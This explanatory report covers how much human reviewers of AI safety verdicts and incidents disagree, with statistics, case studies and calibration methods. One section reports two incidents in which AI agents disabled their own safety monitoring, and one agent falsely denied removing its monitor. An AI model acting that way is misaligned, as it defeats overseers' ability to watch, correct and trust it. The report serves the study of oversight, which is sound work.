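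Perfect agreement on 20 incidents is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because two people who disagree on 14% of incidents overall would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20.

People seem to agree more about which part of a system broke than about who was responsible or what might have happened. Jiao and colleagues' coders had the most trouble deciding whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously, and whether an organisation had broken formal rules or only social norms. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failure modes as provisional.

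Reviewers' backgrounds may also matter. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a classification of AI security incidents and found that coders shared, on average, 71% of the labels that any of them gave an incident. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which one coder had much more background than two others.

AI models can agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators labelled how organisations had responded to incidents, and their labels overlapped by 66%. A language model's labels overlapped by 76% with one annotator's and 81% with the other's. This suggests that the model's interpretations were fairly typical, though not necessarily correct.

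### How serious was it?

Few studies directly measure agreement on the severity of AI incidents. The closest measure is Jiao and colleagues' worst-case flag, which had the lowest agreement of their three measures.

Severity can be hard to rate consistently. In *T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026), three people rated how much the changes to 500 news items altered the likely meaning. Exact agreement was only 17%, rising to 47% when neighbouring levels counted as agreement. Incident reviewers may do better, since they can investigate and usually have written guidelines, but they also have to make judgements before some of the facts are known. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), based on more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

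Reviewers may not agree that there was an incident. The AI Incident Database counts events that nearly caused harm as incidents, while in the OECD's monitor an event that could plausibly lead to harm is classed as a hazard. Two reviewers who have worked with different databases could therefore classify the same near miss differently while both following the rules they learned. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares these definitions and notes that both databases also contain reports that don't describe a single incident at all.

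The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used in software security, is a useful model for recording severity. Reviewers answer separate questions about a flaw, such as how much access an attacker needs and how badly an attack would damage the system. A formula then turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Two reviewers may still give different scores, but their answers show where they disagree.

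An AI company could similarly ask reviewers for separate ratings of the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred and how easily the company could undo it. Suppose two reviewers both say no harm occurred, but one thinks the worst plausible outcome was a lost file and the other thinks it was a stolen database. A single severity score would hide the reason for their disagreement. With separate ratings, the company would know to ask an engineer what the system could access.

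The agreement figures for incidents all come from repeated rating, so they don't measure how much reviewers differ in strictness across a real queue. To measure that, a company would have to assign incoming reports at random or, if its team is small, have every reviewer separately rate the same set of past incidents.

### When an agent switches off its monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which AI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. The first agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated that instruction as a reason to stop the alerts.

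The second agent was moving a program and removed its monitor to match another version of the code. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring and took routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet for the agents' behavior. The company said it could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. It hadn't determined whether they were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

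Careful reviewers could easily classify these two incidents differently. One might call both of them misunderstood instructions. Another might call the second one evasion because the agent made a false statement about the monitor. A third might suspect evasion in both because the agents had thought about the monitoring before they weakened it. The number of evasion incidents would then be zero, one or two, depending on the reviewer, even though all three accepted the same facts.

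The difference affects what a company does next. If the agents misunderstood their instructions, clearer permissions may be enough. If they tend to evade monitoring, the company may need to restrict them or retrain the model. The company could also mistake a change of reviewer for a change in the agents' behavior. Suppose 20 similar incidents occur each year, and one reviewer classes 4 of them as evasion while another would class 12. If the second reviewer takes over, evasion will appear to triple even if the agents behave as before.

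OpenAI already investigates such cases and publishes reports on them, under a process it announced in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A company with a process like this could have two reviewers classify each case separately before they discuss it. Each reviewer could first record what the agent did, what its instructions allowed and whether it said anything false, then answer the question about motive, with "cannot tell" as an option. The company could then publish the number of cases the reviewers disagreed on alongside the number they both called evasion.

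## What reviewer differences do to reliability

Companies average thousands of verdicts into published rates, such as the share of conversations that reviewers flagged. They also act on single verdicts, for example by closing an account. Differences between reviewers make both the rates and the individual decisions less reliable. Companies can make the rates more reliable mainly by using more reviewers in total, but to make a single decision more reliable they need more reviewers on the same case.

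### The error in a published rate

Suppose a few reviewers share a randomly assigned queue equally, and the company wants to know what flag rate a much larger pool of similar reviewers would have produced. The standard error is the typical distance between that rate and the reported one:

standard error = √(reviewer variance / number of reviewers + p(1 − p) / number of cases)

The reviewer variance is the square of the reviewer spread, and p is the flag rate. With a spread of 6.6 percentage points and a flag rate of 30%, as in the team of twenty, the formula gives:

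| Reviewers | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 50,000 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.9 points |

Giving the team of five ten times as many cases hardly improves the estimate. The extra cases show more precisely how strict those five people are, but they don't show how anyone else would have judged. With 5,000 cases, an analyst who considered only the number of cases would report a 95% margin of error of 1.3 points, when the real margin is about 6 points.

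Uneven workloads make this worse, as they did for Anthropic's red-teamers. If one of the five reviewers handles half the cases and the other four split the rest equally, the standard error rises to about 3.7 points.

Differences between reviewers count as error in a safety report because its readers want to learn about the model. They would not count as error if the company only cared how these five people judge cases.

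### Comparing two models or two months

Suppose five reviewers judge 5,000 conversations with an old model, five others judge 5,000 with a new one, and the two models are equally safe. The gap between the reported rates has a standard error of about 4.3 points (3.0 × √2). In a statistical test that doesn't account for differences between reviewers, any gap above 1.8 points would be significant, so the test would find a false difference about two-thirds of the time.

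Staff turnover can change a team's flag rate from one month to the next even if the model hasn't changed. If a team of five replaces a reviewer who flags 22% of cases with one who flags 38%, its flag rate rises by 3.2 percentage points.

Having the same reviewers judge both models largely prevents this, because their general strictness cancels out. The standard error of the gap falls from 4.3 points to about 0.9. The company should mix the two models' conversations at random, since otherwise a reviewer who becomes stricter over time will judge whichever model is reviewed second more harshly.

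Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how the assignment of raters affects whether results replicate, using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. They drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study agreed with every significant difference the first had found. For translations from English to German, this probability roughly doubled when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document, compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though usually less, because it balances a rater's general leniency but not their reactions to particular documents.

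Having the same reviewers score every model doesn't help if they disagree about which model is better. In Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), *Two Emojis of Difference*, three fluent Bangla speakers each scored all the emojis that eight AI models had chosen to express the emotion in 290 sentences. The usual test, which treats the sentences as the sample, showed significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treated the reviewers as the sample showed none.

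When Sadab and Sakhawat left out each of their three raters in turn, the top-ranked model changed in two of the three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another. This was partly because the raters' tastes differed. One gave much higher scores to answers with more emojis, while the other two cared little about the number. The researchers estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would make it reliable.

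With only three raters, the second test could easily miss real differences, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good. Choosing emojis is also much more a matter of taste than applying a written safety policy, so sharing reviewers will probably work better for safety verdicts. A company can check this by calculating the gap between the two models for each reviewer. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points across reviewers, the standard error for five shared reviewers is about 1.6 points, which is worse than 0.9 but much better than 4.3.

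### When a panel decides

For a single decision, a company can ask several reviewers to judge the same case separately and then combine their verdicts. Take a case that 40% of reviewers would flag. A majority of three flags it if two or all three of them do:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

A majority of nine flags it 27% of the time. If one flag out of three is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The table gives the chance of a flag for this case and three others:

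| Reviewers who would flag the case | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of nine | Any one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 27% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

A majority panel moves the verdict towards what most reviewers would say. This protects the user in the first row, who would lose an account only if assigned an unusual reviewer. It helps little in close cases. On the case that 40% of reviewers would flag, two single reviewers would disagree 48% of the time, and two majority panels of three would disagree 46% of the time.

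A rule that flags a case if any panel member flags it can make verdicts less predictable. If 10% of reviewers would flag a case, two single reviewers would disagree on it 18% of the time, and two panels of three using this rule would disagree 40% of the time.

Whether a panel also makes verdicts more accurate depends on why its members disagree. Suppose three reviewers rank all cases in the same order of danger and differ only in their thresholds for flagging one. A panel that flags a case when any member does then gives exactly the verdicts of its strictest member, and a majority panel gives those of the middle one. Either panel only changes the threshold, which the company could do with one reviewer and clearer instructions.

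If reviewers make different mistakes, a majority vote can correct them. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags only 3% of the harmless cases. Flagging a case whenever at least one reviewer does catches 99% of the problems but wrongly flags 27% of the harmless cases.

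*Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) tested majority panels by combining decisions that experts had made separately. Panels of five reduced the variation in hit rates between decision makers by 52% for breast cancer, 54% for skin cancer and 41% for fingerprints. Variation in false alarms and thresholds fell by similar amounts.

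A panel of reviewers can be less accurate than its best member. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, panels reading spine X-rays were more accurate than their average member, but they beat their best member only when the members were similarly skilled. A company that knows who its best reviewer is may do better by sending difficult cases to that person rather than to a panel.

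Majority panels also backfire when most reviewers are wrong. If only 30% of reviewers would recognise a disguised threat, a single reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it, but a majority vote of nine reviewers has only a 10% chance. Kurvers and colleagues point out that in this situation pooling makes decisions more consistent but less accurate.

When reviewers give scores, the company can average them, which keeps more information than a vote. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a model in which averaging k raters' scores for a conversation divides both the variance between raters and the remaining noise by k.

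A one-flag rule makes sense when a missed problem is much worse than a false flag. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company used one to clean up a test of AI coding ability. Ninety-three software developers checked 1,699 tasks for unclear instructions and unfair grading, with three developers on each task. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The company accepted losing some good tasks in exchange for more confidence in the rest.

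The 68.3% doesn't show how many tasks a typical developer would have rejected. On average, each developer could have rejected anywhere from about 23% of tasks, if no two of the three ever objected to the same task, to 68%, if all three always agreed.

### Appeals in one direction

A user who loses an account can appeal, but when a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous conversation, usually nobody appeals, because the people at risk don't know about it. Lenient reviewers therefore have more influence over final outcomes than strict ones.

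Suppose a strict reviewer flags 30% of cases and a lenient one flags 15%, all of which the strict reviewer would flag too. If each gets half the cases and nobody can appeal, the company flags 22.5% overall. Now suppose every flagged user appeals to the other reviewer. A flag then stands only if both reviewers would flag the case, so every case ends as the lenient reviewer would have decided it, and the final rate is 15%.

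If the company instead rechecked only the cleared cases and treated a flag at either stage as final, the strict reviewer would determine every outcome and the rate would be 30%.

If a share f of reviewers would flag a case and every flag goes to a second random reviewer, the case stays flagged only if both reviewers flag it, which has probability f². For a case that 40% of reviewers would flag, that is 16%. If only half of flagged users appeal, it is 28%. In the team of twenty, where reviewers flag 30% of cases and disagree on 22%, appealing every flag would cut the flag rate to 19%, because in half of the disagreements, or 11% of cases, the first reviewer flags and the second clears.

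Requiring a manager to approve every referral to the police has the same effect, because the manager can stop a referral but never sees the cases reviewers didn't refer. A company may reasonably want this protection against wrongful flags. But the requirement effectively raises the threshold for flagging, so the final flag rate will fall even if the model is no safer.

Appeals also give a distorted picture of the reviewers, because they often overturn a strict reviewer's flags but never reveal the threats a lenient reviewer missed. This gives reviewers who want a good record a reason to clear doubtful cases. Sending a random sample of cleared cases to a second reviewer would reveal both kinds of mistake.

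One-sided checking affects research too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a coding benchmark with 731 tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken, and only those were checked further. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them, while a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249. Both reviews could clear tasks the filter had flagged, but neither could catch broken tasks it had missed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%.

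### More items or more raters per item

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a company could have one person rate each of 1,000 outputs or twenty people rate each of 50. The best choice depends on the metric, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which summarizes research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology.

The full study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated comparisons between two AI models, using patterns from real datasets of human ratings. One simulated model gave the same mix of responses as people, and the other was a noisier version of the first. The researchers looked for the fewest ratings needed for a statistical test to distinguish the two.

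Accuracy, one of several metrics tried, checks whether the model's most common answer to each item matches the most common human answer. Total variation, another, compares the full mix of human answers with the model's. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model does so 90% of the time, the model gets full credit on accuracy but is penalized on total variation for the 30-point difference.

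| Dataset | Metric | Ratings needed | Raters per item | Items, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES chatbot conversations | Accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| DICES chatbot conversations | Total variation | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Toxic social media comments | Accuracy | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic social media comments | Total variation | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |

One rater can't show whether opinion on a comment is split 60–40 or 90–10, so measuring total variation requires many raters per item. For accuracy, spending the budget on new items usually helped more than adding raters per item. One exception was a dataset with twelve possible answers, where accuracy worked best with 100 raters per item.

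Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten to capture the range of opinion. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are split well between items and raters per item. We shouldn't take the smallest item counts literally, because six conversations can't cover self-harm, weapons, fraud and the other topics a safety test has to include. The researchers also hadn't checked their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

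The results for translation ratings were similar to those for accuracy. Riley and colleagues found that rating each document once worked better for ranking translation systems by average score than rating half as many documents twice. They caution that their raters were experts and that results may differ for other tasks.

The standard error of an average rating depends on the total number of raters as well as the number per item. If a thousand outputs get one rating each, the standard error will be much larger with five raters than with 500. *Forest vs Tree* does not account for this because it treats each rating as independent, as if each came from a different person.

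A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), tracked who gave each rating. In a simulated comparison with 5,000 DICES ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045, compared with 0.019 when the researchers ignored the raters' identities. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The figure of 1,000 ratings may therefore be too low for a company with a few reviewers who each rate many items.

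### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

Reviewers who had the same training and studied the same examples may make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40% of real problems. If their misses are independent, all three will miss about 6% of the problems. If they all miss the same problems, the panel will still miss 40%, no better than a single reviewer.

Extra reviewers add less when their errors are correlated. For n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as this number of independent reviewers would:

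effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.3, nine reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 3.3.

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI cleaned up with a one-flag rule, probably shared some mistakes. Three developers had checked each of its 500 final tasks, and none had raised a serious objection. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI re-examined 138 of those tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they found. This review found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

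The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because broken tasks are harder to solve. Six engineers are also more likely than three to notice a flaw, so independent misses may explain some of the 82 flawed tasks. Even so, at least 16% of the tasks that three people had passed were flawed.

The standard error of a published rate doesn't account for mistakes that all reviewers share. If training teaches every reviewer to clear any request framed as fiction, the spread between reviewers and the disagreement rate may both fall. The company would then report a smaller margin of error even though its flag rate had become less accurate.

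An AI classifier that shares the reviewers' mistakes can also look as good as a perfect one. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which human labels are right for 90% of items. A perfect classifier agrees with 90% of the labels. A second classifier copies all the human mistakes and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of items. It also agrees with 90% of the labels but is right only 80% of the time. A classifier trained on the same reviewers' verdicts could easily be overrated in this way.

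When cases have a right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend finding it for at least some of them and scoring classifiers against it. A bigger panel of raters is not a reliable substitute. They prove that a single rater can rank two classifiers correctly while a majority vote of three raters reverses the order.

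## Calibrating reviewers

A team can become more consistent by learning the same mistake, so calibration has to do more than bring flag rates together. Its purpose is to make verdicts depend less on the reviewer without making them worse. What will help depends on why the reviewers differ, and the measurements in the earlier sections can narrow down the cause:

| What the company observes | Likely cause | What to try first |
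|---|---|---|
| Reviewers split over one kind of case, and each repeats their own verdict on a retest | They read the policy differently | A clearer rule, with examples |
| Reviewers are equally skilled, but some flag many more cases | They have different thresholds | Feedback on how others judged the same cases |
| A reviewer misses many problems and also flags many harmless cases | Low skill | Training, or reassignment if that fails |
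| A reviewer often reverses their own verdicts on a retest | Tiredness, haste or distraction | Rest and a lower caseload |

Of these remedies, rest breaks and lighter workloads have the least evidence behind them. Among judges who screen Canadian refugee appeals, the quality of decisions declines as workload rises, but this doesn't show how much either change would help.

### Clearer rules

The company should first check how many reviewers are confused, because a new rule for everyone is a clumsy way to correct one person. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how US officials who check disability decisions do this. They chart each judge's errors. If a few judges keep making an error, those judges get training on it. If nearly all of them make it, the officials suspect that the policy is unclear.

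Federal sentencing in the United States gives an idea of how much rules can achieve. Guidelines that took effect in November 1987 sort cases into a grid of 258 boxes by the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record. The top of the range in each box is only 25% above the bottom. Judges could go outside the range in limited circumstances, for example if a defendant had helped prosecute others and the prosecutor agreed.

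Anderson and colleagues found that the typical gap between two judges in the same office fell from about 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to about 11% in 1988–93. Measured in months, the gap fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

The guidelines may not have caused all of the reduction, because the gap seems to have started shrinking before 1987 and Congress was introducing mandatory minimum sentences at about the same time. When the researchers followed the same judges over time, their estimates of the later gap ranged from 8% to 13%, and the smallest improvement could easily be due to chance.

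*Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017), a review of ways to make officials more consistent, cites evidence from Crystal Yang that sentencing rules reduce differences between judges. Yang found that these differences roughly doubled after the Supreme Court made sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. If a company turns a firm rule into a suggestion, its reviewers' verdicts might similarly start to differ more.

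Rules can also move discretion to an earlier step. Anderson and colleagues measured only differences between judges, but two prosecutors may charge the same conduct differently. Similarly, two incident reviewers could follow the same severity grid and still rate an incident differently because they disagree about whether a threat was credible.

Ho and Sherman cite research finding that very complex rules can make officials less consistent. An easy safeguard is to have reviewers apply a draft rule to old cases they disagreed on. If they still disagree, the rule needs more work.

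### Peer review among food inspectors

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial at the health department for Seattle and King County. Half of the food-safety inspectors took part in peer review, and the other half worked as usual. For 16 weeks, each participant spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, scored violations separately, and then discussed where their scores differed. Managers used those differences to write guidance and plan weekly training sessions.

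The two inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, although they were looking at the same kitchen. Ho and Elias (2019) add in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors cited major violations differently even when they agreed about the risks from the food. This suggests that they often agreed on the facts but applied the code differently.

The 60% isn't comparable with a disagreement rate for single verdicts, because an inspection covers many items. If a form had 20 items and two inspectors had a 4.5% chance of disagreeing on each, independently of the other items, they would disagree on at least one item in 60% of inspections.

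Ho measured the programme's effect by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors cited by 17–19%, and differences between inspectors appeared to shrink. Stanford Lawyer reports that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because both groups worked in the same department at the same time. It also measures how inspectors behaved when no colleague was watching. But the trial tested joint visits, discussion and new guidance as a package, so we can't tell which part worked, and it doesn't establish that every extra citation was correct. Substantial differences between inspectors remained, though the department thought the programme useful enough to extend to everyone.

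An AI company could copy the design by having pairs of reviewers judge the same transcripts separately one day a week, then discuss the ones they disagreed on. The duplicated work would take only about a tenth of the team's capacity, plus the time for discussion.

Feedback that merely ranks reviewers is less promising. Ho and Sherman found mixed results from telling employees their rank among peers. In one randomised trial, this lowered trainee health workers' exam scores, and in another, sales improved when a company stopped telling employees their ranks. Reviewers can learn from a rank that they are unusual, but not which verdicts to reconsider.

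The best evidence in the review on training in general comes from doctors. Continuing education slightly improved their performance, and it worked best when it was interactive, combined several methods, lasted longer and brought together small groups from one discipline. Ho and Sherman found virtually no systematic evidence on the training officials get before they start work, the kind organisations typically provide.

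### Feedback to disability judges

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has tried to calibrate its judges on a much larger scale. People who are refused disability benefits can appeal to one of its administrative law judges and then to its Appeals Council. For years the council sent faulty decisions back to judges to reconsider, but the most common faults stayed much the same.

In 2008 the council began to record errors in a standard form. Its staff answer a selection from more than 500 questions about how a judge reached a decision. Judges can compare their work with their peers' through a tool called "How MI Doing?". The council has also been adding short training modules on particular errors, so a judge who keeps misapplying one rule can study that rule instead of taking a general course.

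Ray and Lubbers report that cases sent back to judges fell from 21.8% of the council's decisions in 2010 to 14.3% in 2014. There are reasons to be careful with this figure. Ray was a senior official on the council and helped build the system. No group of judges went without the feedback, so other changes may explain the fall. The council also handled 146 appeals per employee in 2013, up from 100 in 2011, and may have noticed fewer errors because it was busier.

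Federal courts provide a more independent check, and their results were less encouraging. Cases they sent back, as a share of new court filings, fell from 49.5% in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013 but rose to 47.4% in 2014.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claimant's chance of success could be 46 percentage points higher with a lenient judge, at the 95th percentile, than with a strict one, at the 5th. This gap narrowed by only 5 points between 2007 and 2015. Social Security Administration officials credited quality reviews and training, but the agency had never systematically evaluated its reviews, which cost at least $11 million in 2016.

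The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) reports that judges' allowance rates, the share of claims they approve, ranged from 9% to 100% in 2010 and still ranged from 6% to 95% in 2023. However, the number of lenient judges, those who approved more than 70% of claims, had fallen by two-thirds.

When the Social Security Administration (SSA) notices something unusual in a judge's work, it can order a focused review, in which lawyers examine 60 or more of the judge's decisions. In 2017, the SSA Office of the Inspector General followed up on 24 judges who had once had the highest or lowest allowance rates. Ten had been through focused reviews, and seven of them had stopped being outliers or left the agency.

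Across all 24 judges, 16 had stopped being outliers or left. They included 7 of the 10 who had a focused review (70%), which leaves 9 of the 14 who did not (64%). That gap is no real evidence that the reviews made a difference.

AI companies will face the same problem if they retrain only their most unusual reviewers. In the team of twenty from the earlier examples, a reviewer who flags 46 of 100 cases will flag about 41 of the next 100 on average, even with no training, because part of the first result was luck. A manager who had retrained that reviewer could easily mistake the 5-point drop for an effect of the training.

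Reviewers also can't learn from monitoring if nobody tells them the results. *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1984) describes an SSA programme that reviewed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each targeted judge's decisions. The agency had also planned to give the judges individual feedback and counselling, but never did. Ho and Sherman note that as late as 2012, most of the agency's judges weren't learning the results of its quality reviews.

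### Checklists

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they notice different things, as Liu and colleagues found in reviews of NeurIPS papers. They address this with a checklist that draws every reviewer's attention to the same points. To build it, they collected criticisms from past reviews, kept those that a reader could check against the paper, and grouped similar ones into questions.

The questions can be too broad or too narrow. A question about whether a paper compares its method with enough alternatives could apply to almost any paper, while a question about one particular dataset will rarely apply. Liu and colleagues chose a list of 100 questions because, with that many, the overlap between reviews of the same paper was highest relative to the overlap between reviews of different papers. About 16% of the points in one review also appeared in another review of the same paper, compared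 with 6% in a review of a different paper.

The researchers tested the list on 30 NeurIPS papers with simulated reviewers, which were AI models that each concentrated on a few kinds of issue. They measured how far a committee's average score was from the average of the whole pool of reviewers working without a checklist:

mean squared error = variance between reviewers / number of reviewers + bias²

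Bias here is how far the checklist shifts everyone's scores in the same direction. With the checklist, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.21 for one reviewer and from 0.21 to 0.10 for four. These figures imply that the variance fell from 0.82 to about 0.15, while the squared bias rose from zero to about 0.06.

Adding reviewers reduces the variance but not the bias. The checklist therefore helped small committees, but a committee of about ten did just as well without it. On papers from another conference, ICLR, the advantage disappeared with five reviewers. The official NeurIPS checklist reduced the variance as much as the learned one but added more bias.

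Liu and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which 20 people each ranked three papers using a checklist that an AI model had already filled in, and three others without one. They put 22% of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist and 48% without it. The reference order came from NeurIPS reviewers' scores and the checklist from NeurIPS reviewers' criticisms, so the experiment mainly shows that people can learn to judge papers as that conference does. People without the checklist did barely better than guessing, and experienced reviewers might gain much less.

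A company could build a similar list of questions from the reasons its reviewers have given for past verdicts. For an AI agent incident, the questions might include whether the agent had permission to change the monitor and whether it made a false statement about the change. It is safer to have reviewers answer these questions themselves, because if an AI model fills in the answers, every reviewer will start from the same mistakes.

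Liu and colleagues cite a much larger randomised study, covering about 20,000 paper reviews for ICLR 2025, that examined whether giving reviewers AI feedback improved their reviews. Neither that study nor the work on judges and inspectors tested people who rate AI outputs, so a company should try these methods on its own reviewers before relying on them.

### Should every reviewer have the same target flag rate?

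Suppose a company assigns cases to reviewers at random and tells every reviewer to flag 30% of their cases. A user's chance of losing an account would no longer be 22% with one reviewer and 38% with another, and managers could predict how many cases would need follow-up. The company could do this without knowing which verdicts were right. Supporters of the quota can also argue that if every case has one right answer, the reviewers at 22% and 38% can't both be accurate.

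However, reviewers with equal flag rates can still flag different cases. A common target also doesn't account for differences in skill, which is why a common threshold made results worse in the study of radiologists.

Chance also makes a rigid target unreasonable. A reviewer whose true flag rate is 30% will flag between 21 and 39 of 100 random cases about 95% of the time. To flag exactly 30 every time, the reviewer would have to change verdicts for no good reason. The company could average over 2,000 cases, which narrows the range to about 28–32%, but the differences in skill would remain.

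Reviewers may also game the target. Someone who has flagged 25 of their first 90 cases must flag 5 of the last 10, whether or not those users did anything wrong. Ho and Sherman describe similar behaviour in other public services. When officials graded schools on test results, schools put more pupils into categories that didn't count towards the grade. When job-training centres had to meet employment targets, staff manipulated participants' official finish dates.

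Pressure can distort verdicts even without a quota. After King County began to display ratings in restaurant windows, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, which counted towards the rating. Ho and Elias found no sign that kitchens had become safer, using observations from a separate team of inspectors who gave the owners no report. A company could reduce gaming with similar independent checks and by keeping flag rates out of decisions about pay, though a target that nobody enforces may have little effect.

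The target can suppress justified disagreement too. If only the strictest reviewers recognise a new kind of disguised threat, pushing them towards the average makes the team more consistent but less likely to catch those threats. The company can instead investigate the disputed cases and change the policy so that every reviewer can catch the threat. That would also address a fair concern of the target's supporters, that users shouldn't depend on which reviewer happens to understand the policy better.

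The law protects US disability judges from pressure to decide a particular percentage of cases in a particular way. In a 2025 report, the Inspector General defended the differences between judges by noting that the Appeals Council generally considered the decisions of the 24 most extreme judges accurate. For most of these judges, the Council agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed.

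A decision can pass the council's review and still depend on which judge heard the claim. The council asks whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the judge made a legal error, and opposite decisions on the same claim can both pass that test. In one office, one judge approved 91% of claims and another approved 21%. The agency's policy is to assign claims in rotation. If that gave the two judges comparable claims, they would have disagreed on at least 70% of them.

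On balance, reviewers should not have to meet a common target flag rate, though an unusual rate is a good reason to check a reviewer's work. A fixed target would also make the flag rate useless as a measure of safety. If a new model produced twice as many dangerous answers, reviewers required to flag 30% would still flag 30%.

When the company only needs a fair comparison, it can adjust the scores instead of recalibrating the reviewers, as with the severity-adjusted scores for AI outputs. King County does something similar for restaurants, averaging each one's critical violations over four inspections and ranking it against others in the same ZIP code area. Since inspectors mostly work in particular ZIP codes, this removes much of the effect of having a strict inspector, but it also hides any real difference in hygiene between areas.

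### How consistency can increase missed problems

Suppose half of a team judges like reviewer A from the earlier example and the other half like reviewer C. They are equally skilled, but C has a lower threshold. A training programme then teaches everyone to judge like A. The table shows the average results per 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are real problems:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
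| Reviewer spread | 5 points | 0 points |
| Flag rate | 29% | 24% |
| Correct verdicts | 85% | 88% |
| False flags | 120 | 80 |
| Missed problems | 30 | 40 |

The programme removes the differences in strictness and raises accuracy, but the team misses a third more problems. If a miss counts six times as much as a false flag, the weighted total of errors rises from 300 to 320. Training everyone to judge like C would have removed the same differences and lowered the total to 280.

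Discussion between reviewers can also do harm by spreading a wrong verdict. If 6 of 20 reviewers recognise a certain disguised threat and the other 14 persuade them in a calibration meeting that it is fiction, the team will agree perfectly but catch none of these threats. Companies should therefore have an expert who knows the outcome, or has investigated the case, settle disputes in these meetings.

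### Testing a calibration programme

A company with twenty reviewers could test a programme like this:

1. For a month, assign cases at random, send some to two reviewers and plant cases with known answers in the queue.
2. Rank the reviewers by strictness and pair each with their neighbour in the ranking. Toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joins the programme.
3. Run the programme for one group. Give the other group the same caseload, since a lighter load might improve verdicts by itself.
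4. Repeat the measurements with new cases immediately afterwards, and again three months later.
5. Have outside experts re-review a random sample of flagged and cleared cases from both groups and all periods. Mix the cases together and hide the original verdict, the reviewer, the group and the date.
6. Compare how much each group changed, using an analysis chosen before the programme began.

The comparison group helps distinguish the effect of training from luck, a new model or a change in users. The later measurement matters because improvements may not last. Ho and Sherman found that the benefits of several monitoring schemes faded over time.

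Trained reviewers will probably talk to untrained ones in the same office, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. A company could randomise whole offices instead, but it would need quite a few of them. It could also start the programme at different times for different groups, so that everyone eventually gets the training and the later groups serve as a comparison until they start.

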